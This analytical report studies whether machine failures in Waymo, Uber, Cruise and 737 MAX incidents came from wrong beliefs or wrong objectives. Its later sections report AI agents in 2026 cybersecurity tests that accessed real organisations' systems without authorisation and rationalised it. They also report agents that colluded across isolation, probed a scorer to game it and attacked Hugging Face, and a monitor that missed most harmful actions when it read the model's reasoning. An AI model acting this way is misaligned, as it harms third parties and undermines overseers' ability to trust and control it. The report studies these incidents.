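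The car had evidently detected the water, but it could have kept going for several reasons. It may have underestimated the depth, which would be a belief error. It may have estimated the depth correctly but treated stopping in a fast lane, where another car could hit it from behind, as worse than driving through. Or its designers may have given it no response to water on such roads except slowing down. Waymo called what the car detected "potentially untraversable", which suggests that the car's estimate was uncertain. Uncertainty makes the cause especially hard to diagnose, because the car would slow down and keep going whether it slightly underestimated the danger or penalized it slightly too little.

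On the day of the incident, Waymo began using weather restrictions and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. This interim remedy reduces the danger whatever the cause was, so it gives no further clue about the cause. NHTSA replied that the company had not yet supplied a remedy and would have to amend its report.

### Thirteen drives into construction zones

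Waymo's June 2026 construction-zone recall covers 3,871 vehicles, and its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 events. In Phoenix, one car on April 11 and five on April 19 drove past signs for closed ramps and into construction zones that the road authorities had planned. Waymo writes that these cars did not recognise the signs, so at least the first step was a belief error.

On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into the construction area. The company says the software was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

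This could mean that some of the seven cars had the wrong priorities and others didn't recognise the zone, that every car had both faults, or that Waymo didn't know. On May 19, the company restricted freeway driving until it could identify the root causes. But Waymo used the same wording in its June 17 version, before the remedy had reached every car, and in the amended version of July 2, after it had. If the engineers had separated the causes by July 2, the company didn't report it.

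They may also have been unable to separate the two causes. Suppose, for illustration, that a planner multiplies the probability that a lane is closed by a penalty for entering a closed lane. The cones make it nearly certain that the lane is closed, but the car puts the probability at 30 per cent, and its penalty is only 30 per cent of what its designers intended. The expected penalty for driving in is then about 9 per cent of what it should be. Correcting one of the faults raises that to about 30 per cent, which may or may not be enough to keep the car out. In such a case, "and/or" would be a fair description, and it would be a mistake to look for a single cause.

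Elliot Slade described one of these rides in a story from the San Francisco station KGO, carried by ABC11 Raleigh-Durham. In May, about five minutes into a trip along Highway 101, his Waymo reached a construction zone. It first tried to merge into other lanes. "It went through the cones and then sped up straight away," Slade said. A highway patrol car chased the robotaxi, and someone shouted at it to stop, before it left the zone and took an exit into a residential neighbourhood. Slade and his fiancé feared for their lives.

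The ride fits both parts of Waymo's explanation. If the software had classified the closed lane as open, the car would be expected to speed up once it was in it. The attempts to merge suggest that the car was trying to get around something, and if the software rated the traffic beside it as the greater danger, it might have taken the closed lane even after classifying it as probably closed. Slade could see the signs, lights and cones, but he could not tell whether the software had detected them.

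Waymo's remedy covers both possibilities. The new software is better at recognising freeway construction zones and ranks them higher relative to other hazards. It also slows the car when it detects a possible construction zone. This change suggests that the old software did not reliably slow down even after detecting one, which would be a fault in how it responded to what it detected. The company also improved the car's response to emergency vehicles there and gave its remote staff more ways to help.

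### Back on the freeway, and off again

Waymo began to resume freeway trips on June 25, and by June 29 every car capable of driverless operation had the new software. Its cars still entered closed lanes, and Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight such incidents between October 1 and November 6. On November 6, Waymo updated its software again to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall document quoted by Wilkins (2026) in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes that workers had closed with cones.

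California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state, banned Waymo from its freeways on November 11. The department called the company's freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" (ABC News, *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents*, 2026). The DMV cited three cars that entered an active construction zone on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and a car that tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were setting up a blockade on Interstate 280. According to Rivers, that car briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way. Waymo pointed out that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit. It then suspended freeway trips in its other markets too. This was Waymo's second halt to freeway rides in California within a year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series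 Of Incidents*).

When a car overtakes a police blockade, or keeps going while officers shout at it to stop, its software may have treated the patrol cars as slow traffic or failed to recognise the shouting as directed at the car. This is a simpler explanation than an attempt to get away, which the behaviour can resemble. No filing describes a car that acted to avoid being stopped, but the filings describe behaviour only in outline, so this is weak evidence that none did.

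On November 19, Waymo filed two more recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. The recall for closed freeway lanes (26E086) had no final remedy when Rivers wrote about it on November 30, and Waymo was keeping its cars off freeways. Wilkins attributes the phrase "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes to the DMV but links to the recall document. If the phrase is Waymo's, the company now puts failure to recognise the closure first and no longer mentions a competing hazard.

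This would make sense if the June update had corrected the priorities but not the recognition. The update may also have corrected neither completely. Because Waymo changed recognition, priorities and speed together, the result could not show which had been at fault. Waymo also has not published how far its cars drove on freeways before and after June, so outsiders can't tell whether the entries became rarer.

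The second November recall concerns people who direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. This looks like a belief error, because the car seems to have treated the instruction as over when it could no longer see the officer. Waymo completed the update for this recall on November 6, before filing the recall.

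Before California lifts the ban, Waymo has to provide evidence that its cars can safely detect construction zones and emergency vehicles and respond to them. The DMV would keep the cars off the freeway whether they failed to detect these things because of poor recognition or responded badly because of bad priorities.

### A rolling stop that Tesla intended

In early 2022, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars because its driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving Beta, could take them through stop signs without stopping. The software was working as designed. Tesla's engineers had programmed a "rolling stop" that let a car pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph, but only if it detected no moving vehicles, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, visibility was good enough, and every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less. Tesla removed the feature with a software update. Elon Musk,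 its chief executive, said there had been no safety issue.

The car's information about the road could all have been correct, and it was doing what its designers wanted, so it was not misaligned with them. Its behaviour conflicted with traffic law and with the expectations of anyone who relied on other drivers to stop. The case is therefore a dispute between people about what the car should do, but the recall used the same process and form as one for a car that didn't recognise a sign.

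Waymo's school-bus case falls in between. The company's engineers intended the cars to keep out of the way of buses, but not by driving past a stop arm. They gave a reasonable aim too high a priority in a situation they had evidently not foreseen.

### Defect or misspecified objective?

An engineer would probably call a wrong ranking a software defect, while an alignment researcher might call it a misspecified objective. American law doesn't require a choice between these descriptions. It defines defects to include those in a vehicle's performance, as well as in its components or materials. NHTSA listed the construction-zone problem simply under self-driving software, a category that covers both a missed sign and a badly chosen weight.

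Engineers draw a finer distinction. ISO 26262, an international standard for road vehicles, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics or software. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, either from limited performance, such as a camera that can't cope with glare, or from an inadequate specification. An inadequate specification is close to what alignment researchers mean by a misspecified objective. If Waymo's engineers deliberately ranked clearing the way for a bus above waiting for it, without thinking of stop arms, their specification was inadequate. If they specified the right order and a programmer coded it wrongly, the car would behave the same way, but the cause would be an ordinary malfunction.

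Alignment researchers also disagree about what counts as misalignment. A wrong ranking fits Carlsmith's definition of misaligned behaviour well, but Shah and colleagues also require the system to cause harm knowingly. The car had stopped or was stopping for the school bus, so it had registered the bus. However, Waymo doesn't suggest that the software represented the company's intentions or the danger to a child. Shah and colleagues would therefore have more reason to call the wrong ranking a mistake.

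One argument for "defect" is that it leaves responsibility with the manufacturer. "Misaligned" can suggest a machine with plans of its own, when one sensible rule simply overrode another. The best argument for "misspecified objective" is that it affects where engineers look next. If the software ranks clearing the way above waiting for a school bus, sharper cameras won't correct that, and the software may also rank clearing the way above waiting for a police officer's signal. A team that records the problem as a school-bus bug might correct that one case and leave the rest.

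Both labels can be right, since one determines who has to make the repair and the other identifies what needs repairing. If people wrote the school-bus ranking, then on Waymo's own description it was a modest case of a misspecified objective. But the software may have learned the ranking instead. Waymo also trains its driving software by reward in simulation, and a car could have learned to clear the way for buses because doing so nearly always earned points in training. The objective would then be misgeneralised, and the engineers would have to change the training cases as well as the ranking. Waymo uses the word "prioritize" in both the school-bus and the construction-zone filings, and it could describe either a written rule or learned behaviour.

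### How far to trust the manufacturer

The filings are good evidence of dates, software versions and how the cars behaved. NHTSA can penalise a company for a false or incomplete report, and many of the events also led to police citations or had witnesses. Waymo's statements about causes are harder to judge. An admission that a car ranked hazards inappropriately looks credible because it is embarrassing, but it can also help the company by implying that the sensors worked. In the school-bus filing, for example, Waymo stresses that the system for detecting and avoiding people remained fully functional as the cars drove past.

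The company also decides what to count. It identified the 12 citations as related to this behaviour and chose which 13 construction-zone events to list. It writes that it restricted freeway driving after considering "these and other events".

None of the three filings gives the probability a car assigned to a lane being closed, the weight it placed on entering a closed lane, or the result of replaying the drive with either value corrected. Engineers could use those figures to determine how many of the seven Bay Area cars had recognised the cones. NHTSA's school-bus query is supposed to establish what caused the incidents that occurred after the remedy, and the regulator will need the same kind of data from Waymo's logs to do so.

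## Accident and incident investigations

Investigators who have a machine's logs can see what the software estimated from moment to moment and which rule it then followed. Recall filings usually omit this information. The best-documented physical cases are two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, an Uber test car that killed a woman in 2018, and a Cruise robotaxi that dragged another in 2023. In 2026, investigators also studied AI agents that had entered real computer systems during tests. Those agents made no physical decisions, but they left written reasoning, and the investigators had to decide whether the agents had misunderstood their situation or had the wrong aim.

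### One faulty sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

Software can work against the people in charge of a machine without any machine learning. The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. Boeing added a program called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make it handle like the older models. MCAS read the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the angle was too high while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

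The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. On Lion Air Flight 610, in October 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high because a repair shop had miscalibrated it. MCAS pushed the nose down, although the aircraft was not close to stalling. The pilots brought the nose back up with switches on their control columns, and five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS pushed it down again. This happened more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, a false reading from one sensor set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, and 157 people died.

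MCAS had no representation of the pilots or their attempts to overrule it, though from the cockpit the aircraft could easily have seemed to be trying to dive. The system applied one rule to one number, the measured angle of attack, and would not have activated if that number had been correct. The immediate fault was therefore the incorrect angle reading, not the system's goal.

The Indonesian investigators nevertheless put much of the blame on the rule. The nine contributing factors in their final report include the badly calibrated sensor, but also Boeing's reliance on a single sensor, its incomplete review of repeated activations and its assumptions about how pilots would respond. Boeing wanted software that would help pilots, but the rule it wrote could keep counteracting their inputs for as long as a sensor stayed wrong. Each time the crew raised the nose, their action was evidence that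 the reading was false, but the rule did not take it into account.

Boeing changed both how MCAS checks its sensor readings and how it responds to them. The revised system compares the two sensors and stays off if they disagree by 5.5 degrees or more. It activates only once for each high reading, and the pilots can always counter it by pulling on the control column.

### Uber's test car in Tempe

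On the night of March 18, 2018, an SUV running Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. Uber gave its data on the whole 39-minute drive to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates serious transport accidents. Investigators used the data to reconstruct how the software had classified her.

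| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None in the SUV's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
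| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the SUV's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the SUV's way |

The sensors detected the pedestrian in good time, but the software repeatedly mispredicted her movement. It used an object's class and earlier positions to predict where the object would go. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would travel along that lane, and it treated an unknown object as stationary. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the earlier positions, which were the evidence that she was walking across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people who cross away from a crosswalk.

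These were belief errors, and they lasted until 1.2 seconds before the impact. The software then correctly predicted a collision, but the car still didn't brake. Avoiding her would have taken harder braking than Uber allowed the software to use, and in such an emergency the software suppressed braking for one second. During that second, it checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the human operator had a chance to take over. Uber told the NTSB that it added the delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason.

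After that second, the software would brake hard only if hard braking could still prevent the collision. Hard braking could not prevent it, so the car sounded an alarm and began to slow gently. Uber relied on the operator to handle emergencies, but the alarm came 0.2 seconds before the impact.

The NTSB's speeds allow a rough estimate of how much this rule increased the impact speed. The car hit her at 39 mph. If it had braked within its normal limits from the moment it recognised the emergency, it would have hit her at about 35 mph, or at about 18 mph if the brakes had reached their permitted maximum at once. A pedestrian is much more likely to survive a collision at 18 mph than at 39.

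Correcting the earlier predictions would have helped more. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact. The car could then have stopped before the situation became an emergency, and the one-second delay would not have applied. Uber was making this claim about its own product, and by then it had also changed the braking rule. But the claim fits the timeline, in which the false predictions took up more than four of the 5.6 seconds available.

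The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* gives the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It lists Uber's inadequate safety procedures and poor supervision of operators as contributing factors. Accident boards look for whoever could have prevented a crash, and here that was the operator's job. The evidence on whether the software's predictions were false or its rule set a bad priority is in the timeline, because the formal finding doesn't address that question.

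### The Cruise robotaxi that pulled over

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of an empty robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi, owned by the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, hit her, ran over her and stopped. A twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence from two reports that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering firm Exponent.

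Exponent found that the car moved a second time because its software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. Cruise's recall filing, published by NHTSA, explains that the software chose between pulling over and staying put based on what else was involved in the collision, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. Pulling over was meant to reduce danger and disruption to traffic, as Fortune (2023) reported, but Cruise acknowledged that it was the wrong response with a person on the ground in front of the car. The car also failed to register that it was already in the lane next to the kerb, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

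If Cruise's account is right, the same rule would have kept the car still had it classified the collision correctly. In that case, the car was much like the first of the two cars at the closed lane, which had the right priorities but a bad estimate.

Koopman accepts the misclassification but thinks the design was also at fault. The car had tracked the woman for most of the 38 seconds before it hit her. Afterwards, her legs stayed in view of its left-hand camera, and one wheel spun because her body was holding the car back. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds and could see and hear what had happened, but the car was already moving. Koopman argues that it should have needed their permission to move. Exponent itself concedes that an attentive human driver would have realised there had been an impact and investigated before driving on.

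This objection is about the level of certainty a car should require before it moves. Suppose, for illustration, that dragging a person is 100,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a few minutes. The car should then stay put unless the probability that nobody is underneath is above 99.999 per cent. It had just hit something where it had last detected a pedestrian, so no sound estimate could have put the probability that high. A rule based only on the most likely type of collision ignores how much worse one mistake is than the other. The designers could have written such a rule simply by assuming that the classification would be right, without placing a low value on the woman's life.

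A few seconds earlier, while the woman was on the crosswalk in the robotaxi's own lane, the car had accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because it predicted that she would be out of the way before it arrived. The prediction was correct, but the car arguably still behaved badly. California law requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to take due care and to slow down or do whatever else is necessary for safety, and Koopman thinks the car may have broken that law. Better perception would not have changed this, since the car had perceived her correctly.

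She then stopped in the next lane, in front of the other car. The robotaxi's predictions for her and the other car were consistent with a collision, but its software did not account for other road users hitting each other. Immediate braking would have avoided her even 0.78 seconds before the impact. The robotaxi sent its first braking command about half a second later.

Exponent found no hardware or software failure, so these were weaknesses in a system that was working as built. In the timeline Koopman takes from Exponent's report, the software lost track of the pedestrian two seconds before the impact and then tracked her only intermittently. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) covers only part of this sequence when it summarises the firm as finding that the car accurately detected, classified and tracked her.

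The two reports also had limits that suited the client. Koopman notes that both treated safety engineering as outside their scope, and Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and GM. A company can more easily accept a finding that its software misread one collision than a finding that its cars move off too readily after any collision.

### Why Anthropic judged its models misaligned

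Unlike cars, the AI agents of 2026 could describe what they believed, but this was less helpful than it sounds. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' real systems. Each model was doing an exercise that required it to find secret information belonging to a fictional target. Its instructions stated that it had no internet access, but it did, because somebody had misconfigured the test environment.

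Anthropic first regarded these incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models repeatedly wrote that the internet they were using was simulated. It changed this view in September. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* adds a fourth incident and concludes that the models showed biased reasoning and recklessness. Anthropic also concedes that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said they were.

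The company's main test was a form of counterfactual replay. Its researchers cut off the record of an incident at a chosen point, edited the evidence the model could see and let the model continue from there. They did this many times for each of the first three incidents.

| Model | What the researchers added | Carried on without it | Carried on with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Signs that the internet was real | About 45% | About 45% |
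| Claude Mythos 5 | A flat statement that it was real | About 45% | 0% by the same route |
| Internal research model | A statement in its own reasoning that the situation was real | 94.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Signs that the target was a real business | 69% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | 69% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator prohibiting access | 69% | 0% |

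Opus 4.7 had found a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one and assumed that the real company was part of the exercise. It never thought the target was simulated, but it wrongly believed it had permission, which is why only the notices about permission changed its behaviour. When the researchers asked who had authorised it to touch a real company's system, it admitted in every sample that nobody had. It raised the question without being asked in only 1.5 per cent of replays. Anthropic calls this reckless.

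Anthropic was most worried about Mythos 5. When the researchers added signs that the internet was real, the share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it went ahead with its harmful plan just as often. A planner that multiplies the probability of harm by a penalty would have become more cautious as the evidence grew. Mythos 5 abandoned the plan only when the evidence was conclusive, and even then, in 22 per cent of replays, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

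The researchers also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, without any other context. The copies judged that 79 per cent of it came from real systems, whereas the model in the incident had clearly said so after only 1 per cent of its actions. Part of this gap is reasonable because the model in the incident, unlike the copies, had instructions stating that it had no internet access, and it was right to give them some weight. That doesn't explain why the model kept acting the same way after new evidence changed what it wrote.

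Other answers suggested that the model was defending a decision it had already made. When it admitted some chance of real harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56 per cent of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7 per cent. It was also about twice as likely to acknowledge harm in a note it had been told was private.

This is why Anthropic did not think the false belief excused the models. The Cruise car's misclassification came from a collision detector and did not depend on whether the car had somewhere to go, but in Mythos 5 and the internal research model, the task seems to have influenced the belief. Correcting such a belief once may not help for long. When the internal model saw only unambiguous evidence that its targets were real, it left them alone in every replay, but it then always began searching for other targets that might be simulated.

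The same model stopped when it had an acceptable way to do so. Its original target had shut down partway through the exercise, which made the task impossible. When the researchers changed the instructions to let the model end a broken exercise without penalty, it always did so within four turns of discovering the problem. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon an impossible exercise, but the command for doing so didn't work.

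Training may explain part of this. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, so the conclusion "this isn't real" has usually been correct. As with the coin at the end of the level, a pattern that held in training stopped holding later, although here the model learned a belief from it instead of a goal. Anthropic found no single root cause, but it did find that leaving out some exercises that reward a model for accepting failure had probably made Mythos 5 worse. A version trained with more exercises of this kind averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

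Anthropic was assessing its own products, and language models graded most of the results. The replays also started from records that already contained harmful behaviour, which may have encouraged more of it. Tools for reading the models' internal states gave only weak signs that Mythos 5 had doubts it didn't write down. The company's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. They agreed that the models pursued nothing beyond the exercise, and Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

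Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a test by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute had given it internet access deliberately, so a wrong setting cannot explain this incident. Anthropic's assessment does not cover it.

### What OpenAI's agents were after

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examines why in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of its staff and a contractor spent six days at OpenAI with access to about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning.

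They looked at 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour for recruits. Most agents gave several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring program, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or other agents' records | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
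| A way to reset their target | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

In about 60 of the 100 cases, the main motive was to learn how the scoring worked, and in about 30 it was to find solutions or records. Many of the agents had exercises that could not be solved in the intended way. They had already found the right answers another way, but believed that the scorer would read their records and reject answers obtained improperly.

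That belief was false. OpenAI had set up no such check, and the agents could have passed by simply submitting their answers. The mistake helped to cause the attack, since the agents were looking for a way around a check that didn't exist. If someone had corrected it, the agents could have submitted answers that they knew broke the rules, and Hugging Face might not have been attacked. But they would still have been pursuing a passing score instead of the exercise they had been given.

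METR found many agents that recognised the attack as outside their task, and none that concluded it was part of it. One agent acknowledged this but added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. A search of all the records found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did so.

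The evidence for a misaligned objective is thus stronger here than in Anthropic's incidents. It also partly supports the theory of instrumental goals. Two-thirds of the agents in the sample sought access or credentials that might be useful later, the sort of resource-gathering Omohundro predicted. There is less support for self-preservation, since many agents risked failing their own exercise to run an experiment for the others, and some ended their own runs. One OpenAI researcher suggested that training in cooperation might explain this.

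METR could not establish where the objective came from. It had agreed with OpenAI on a list of questions that left out training. The main model was also unavailable, so METR could not replay its decisions with edited evidence as Anthropic did. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full inquiry should cover whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned remedies would work.

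AI agents also did most of the reading, and METR had no time to check their count of motives carefully. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. METR's conclusions therefore depend heavily on what agents wrote about themselves, and such writing misled Anthropic at first. But many of OpenAI's agents wrote that their actions were out of bounds, which is harder to explain as a rationalisation than the excuses Mythos 5 wrote for its actions.

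### From computer systems to cars and robots

How engineers build a machine determines whether its goal can distort its estimates of its surroundings. In a car with separate perception and planning modules, a planner that gives too much weight to speed can still drive dangerously, but it can't remove a pedestrian from the estimate it receives. The Uber and Cruise logs contain many bad estimates, but no sign that a goal of keeping the car moving produced them.

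A language model that directs a robot has no such barrier, because the same network interprets the scene and decides what to do. If it could not otherwise complete its task, it might conclude that an obstacle is a dummy or that a warning is part of a drill. None of these investigations found this behavior in a robot. The risk is plausible, though, because developers also train and test robot models in simulators, where nobody can get hurt.

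Anthropic's experience also gives investigators reason to be careful about using a machine's own account as evidence. When Anthropic ran one of its monitoring systems on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions. When the researchers removed the model's reasoning and left the actions and their results, it flagged about half. Investigators of a robot accident would do well to establish what the robot did and what its sensors recorded before reading its explanation.

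Some features of the incidents would rarely apply to physical machines. The exercises told the models to break into something, and the developers had switched off the safeguards that normally block this. Anthropic's runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, long enough for a mistaken idea to take hold, whereas a car has about a second to respond to a pedestrian. For a robot that works on its own all day, the more relevant finding is probably that agents behaved worst when they could neither finish a task nor properly give it up.

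### One case and a million miles

A case study can establish a cause because investigators can ask what would have happened if one thing had been different, but it gives little evidence of how often that cause operates. Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash* reports that when Cruise recalled its software, it estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A tenfold range is modest for a rare event. If a fleet has had exactly one such crash, the usual 95 per cent interval for the expected number over the same distance runs from about 0.03 to 5.6.

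Large searches don't necessarily give an incident rate either. Anthropic searched about 481 million records and found only its four known incidents. Dividing four by 481 million would be wrong, because few of those runs involved both an impossible exercise and an accidental connection to the internet. When the company recreated such conditions in simulation, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs and the newer Mythos 5.1 in 33 per cent, but another AI system was actively trying to provoke harmful behaviour.

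Investigators also see a biased sample. They open a case after somebody has been hurt or a company has found a break-in, so they never examine a car whose priorities are slightly wrong but which has not yet hurt anyone. In all three physical cases, investigators could read the software's rules separately from its estimates. They found wrong estimates and badly chosen rules, but no learned goal that the machine was competently pursuing against its designers' wishes. A network that turns camera images directly into steering would be more likely to contain such a goal, and investigators would be less likely to find it in the logs.

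## Fleet statistics, incident registers and surveys

Crash counts over hundreds of millions of miles can show how rare accidents are, which investigating a single accident can't. The counts include crashes from every cause, whether the car misread the road, steered badly or pursued the wrong objective. A low total therefore means that wrong objectives can't have caused many crashes so far, but it doesn't show which crashes, if any, they caused.

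### Waymo's 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. On its safety page, the company compares their crashes with an estimate for human drivers in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
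| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag opens in the car itself | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

The first row amounts to about three serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Because the count is small, the usual 95 per cent interval is wide, from 0.6 to 8.8, but even 8.8 would be only about 15 per cent of the human figure. On the streets where Waymo has driven so far, serious crashes from all causes, including any wrong objective, probably happen less than once per 30 million miles.

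Waymo's researchers estimate human crash rates from police crash records and state mileage figures for the counties where Waymo's cars operate. They keep only passenger vehicles, leave out freeways, and give more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most, since crashes are more common in dense areas. They also count crashed vehicles instead of crashes, so a collision between two human drivers adds two vehicles to the human total, while a collision between a robotaxi and a human driver adds one to Waymo's.

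Many minor injuries never get reported to police, so the researchers raise the human injury rate to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates go unreported. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 and Waymo's advantage would fall from 82 to about 74 per cent. The airbag comparison has no such correction and still shows an 82 per cent difference, so the correction can't explain most of the gap.

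The method has passed peer review, most recently in Waymo's own study of 56.7 million miles, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo also carried out a partly independent check using insurance claims, which are closer to a measure of fault. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers, and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of recent car models. Hawkins (2026) reports that some safety advocates consider Waymo's data incomplete. Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven enough miles to give a separate result on deaths, and it does not publish judgements of who was at fault.

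In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) count 537 crash reports for automated cars from several companies in the United States in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. They estimate that mileage rose faster, from about 57 million to 187 million miles, so reports per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.5. Their mileage figures are rough, based on a trade association's estimates and Waymo's announcements. NHTSA also stopped requiring reports of some minor crashes in June 2025, which could account for part of the fall.

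### Why a good crash record says little about goals

Waymo reported no collisions when its cars drove past stopped school buses, so those manoeuvres added nothing to its crash rate. The drives into closed freeway lanes don't appear in the comparison either, because it covers only surface streets. A crash rate also leaves out cases where a robotaxi delays an ambulance without hitting anything. In July 2026, the head of NHTSA told self-driving car companies to address a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026).

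Even when a wrong priority causes collisions, it may barely change the average injury rate. Suppose a certain kind of roadworks comes up once every million miles, the car always makes the dangerous choice there, and one such choice in a hundred injures somebody. In 271 million miles, the car would make that choice 271 times and cause about three injury crashes, out of Waymo's total of roughly 182. Removing the fault would lower the injury rate from 0.67 to 0.66 per million miles. But if the company expanded to a city where such roadworks were a hundred times as common, the same fault would cause about 270 injury crashes over the same distance, more than all other causes combined.

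Averages can also hide a fault that came with one software release. Waymo combines the miles from all its releases, because dividing them by release would leave too few crashes for a reliable comparison. The release that made the school-bus problem worse was in wide use for only about two months.

The figures by crash type are slightly more informative. Waymo's cars had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than the human benchmark, and 93 per cent fewer with pedestrians, but only 48 per cent fewer rear-end crashes. The 88 rear-end crashes make up nearly half of the company's total. Waymo's table doesn't separate those in which the robotaxi hit another car from those in which another car hit it.

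If most were of the second kind, inattentive human drivers might be to blame. The robotaxi might also have braked for an obstacle that wasn't there, which would be a belief error, or its designers might have given an unlikely hazard so much weight that it braked when a sensible driver would not. All three causes would produce the same entry in the data. A rise in crashes would be just as hard to interpret, since dirty sensors could cause it without any change in the car's objective.

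NHTSA may eventually collect evidence about how automated cars drive as well as about their collisions. A notice on the Office of Management and Budget's regulatory website describes a planned rule on these cars, for which NHTSA expects to identify repeatable tests of their behaviour, along with measures to predict and track safety.

### What the registers record about cause

The 1,021 reports for 2025 come from a register that NHTSA has kept since 2021, when it first ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) defines a crash as a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage or injury. Companies must report a crash within five days if somebody dies or goes to hospital, a vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist, an airbag opens, or a vehicle needs towing. They report less serious crashes monthly. The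 order covers a robotaxi that makes two other cars collide, even if nothing touches the robotaxi, but not one that drives through a closed lane without an impact.

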